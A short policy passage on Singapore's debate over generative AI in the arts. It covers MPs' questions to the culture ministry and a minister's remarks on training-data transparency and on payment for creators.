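In August 2026, MP Alex Yam asked the culture ministry (MCCY) whether it had assessed generative AI's impact on the arts and how it would safeguard creative livelihoods, and fellow MP Choo Pei Ling asked whether it had carried out or commissioned any studies. MCCY's *Navigating Generative AI in Singapore's Arts and Creative Sectors* (2026) includes both questions.

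Murali Pillai, the Minister of State for Law, told Parliament in March 2025 that the government was studying requests from creators and other stakeholders for more transparency from AI companies about their training material and more control over their own work. Transparency would help composers find out whether a music generator had been trained on their jingles, but under the current exception they might still have no right to payment.
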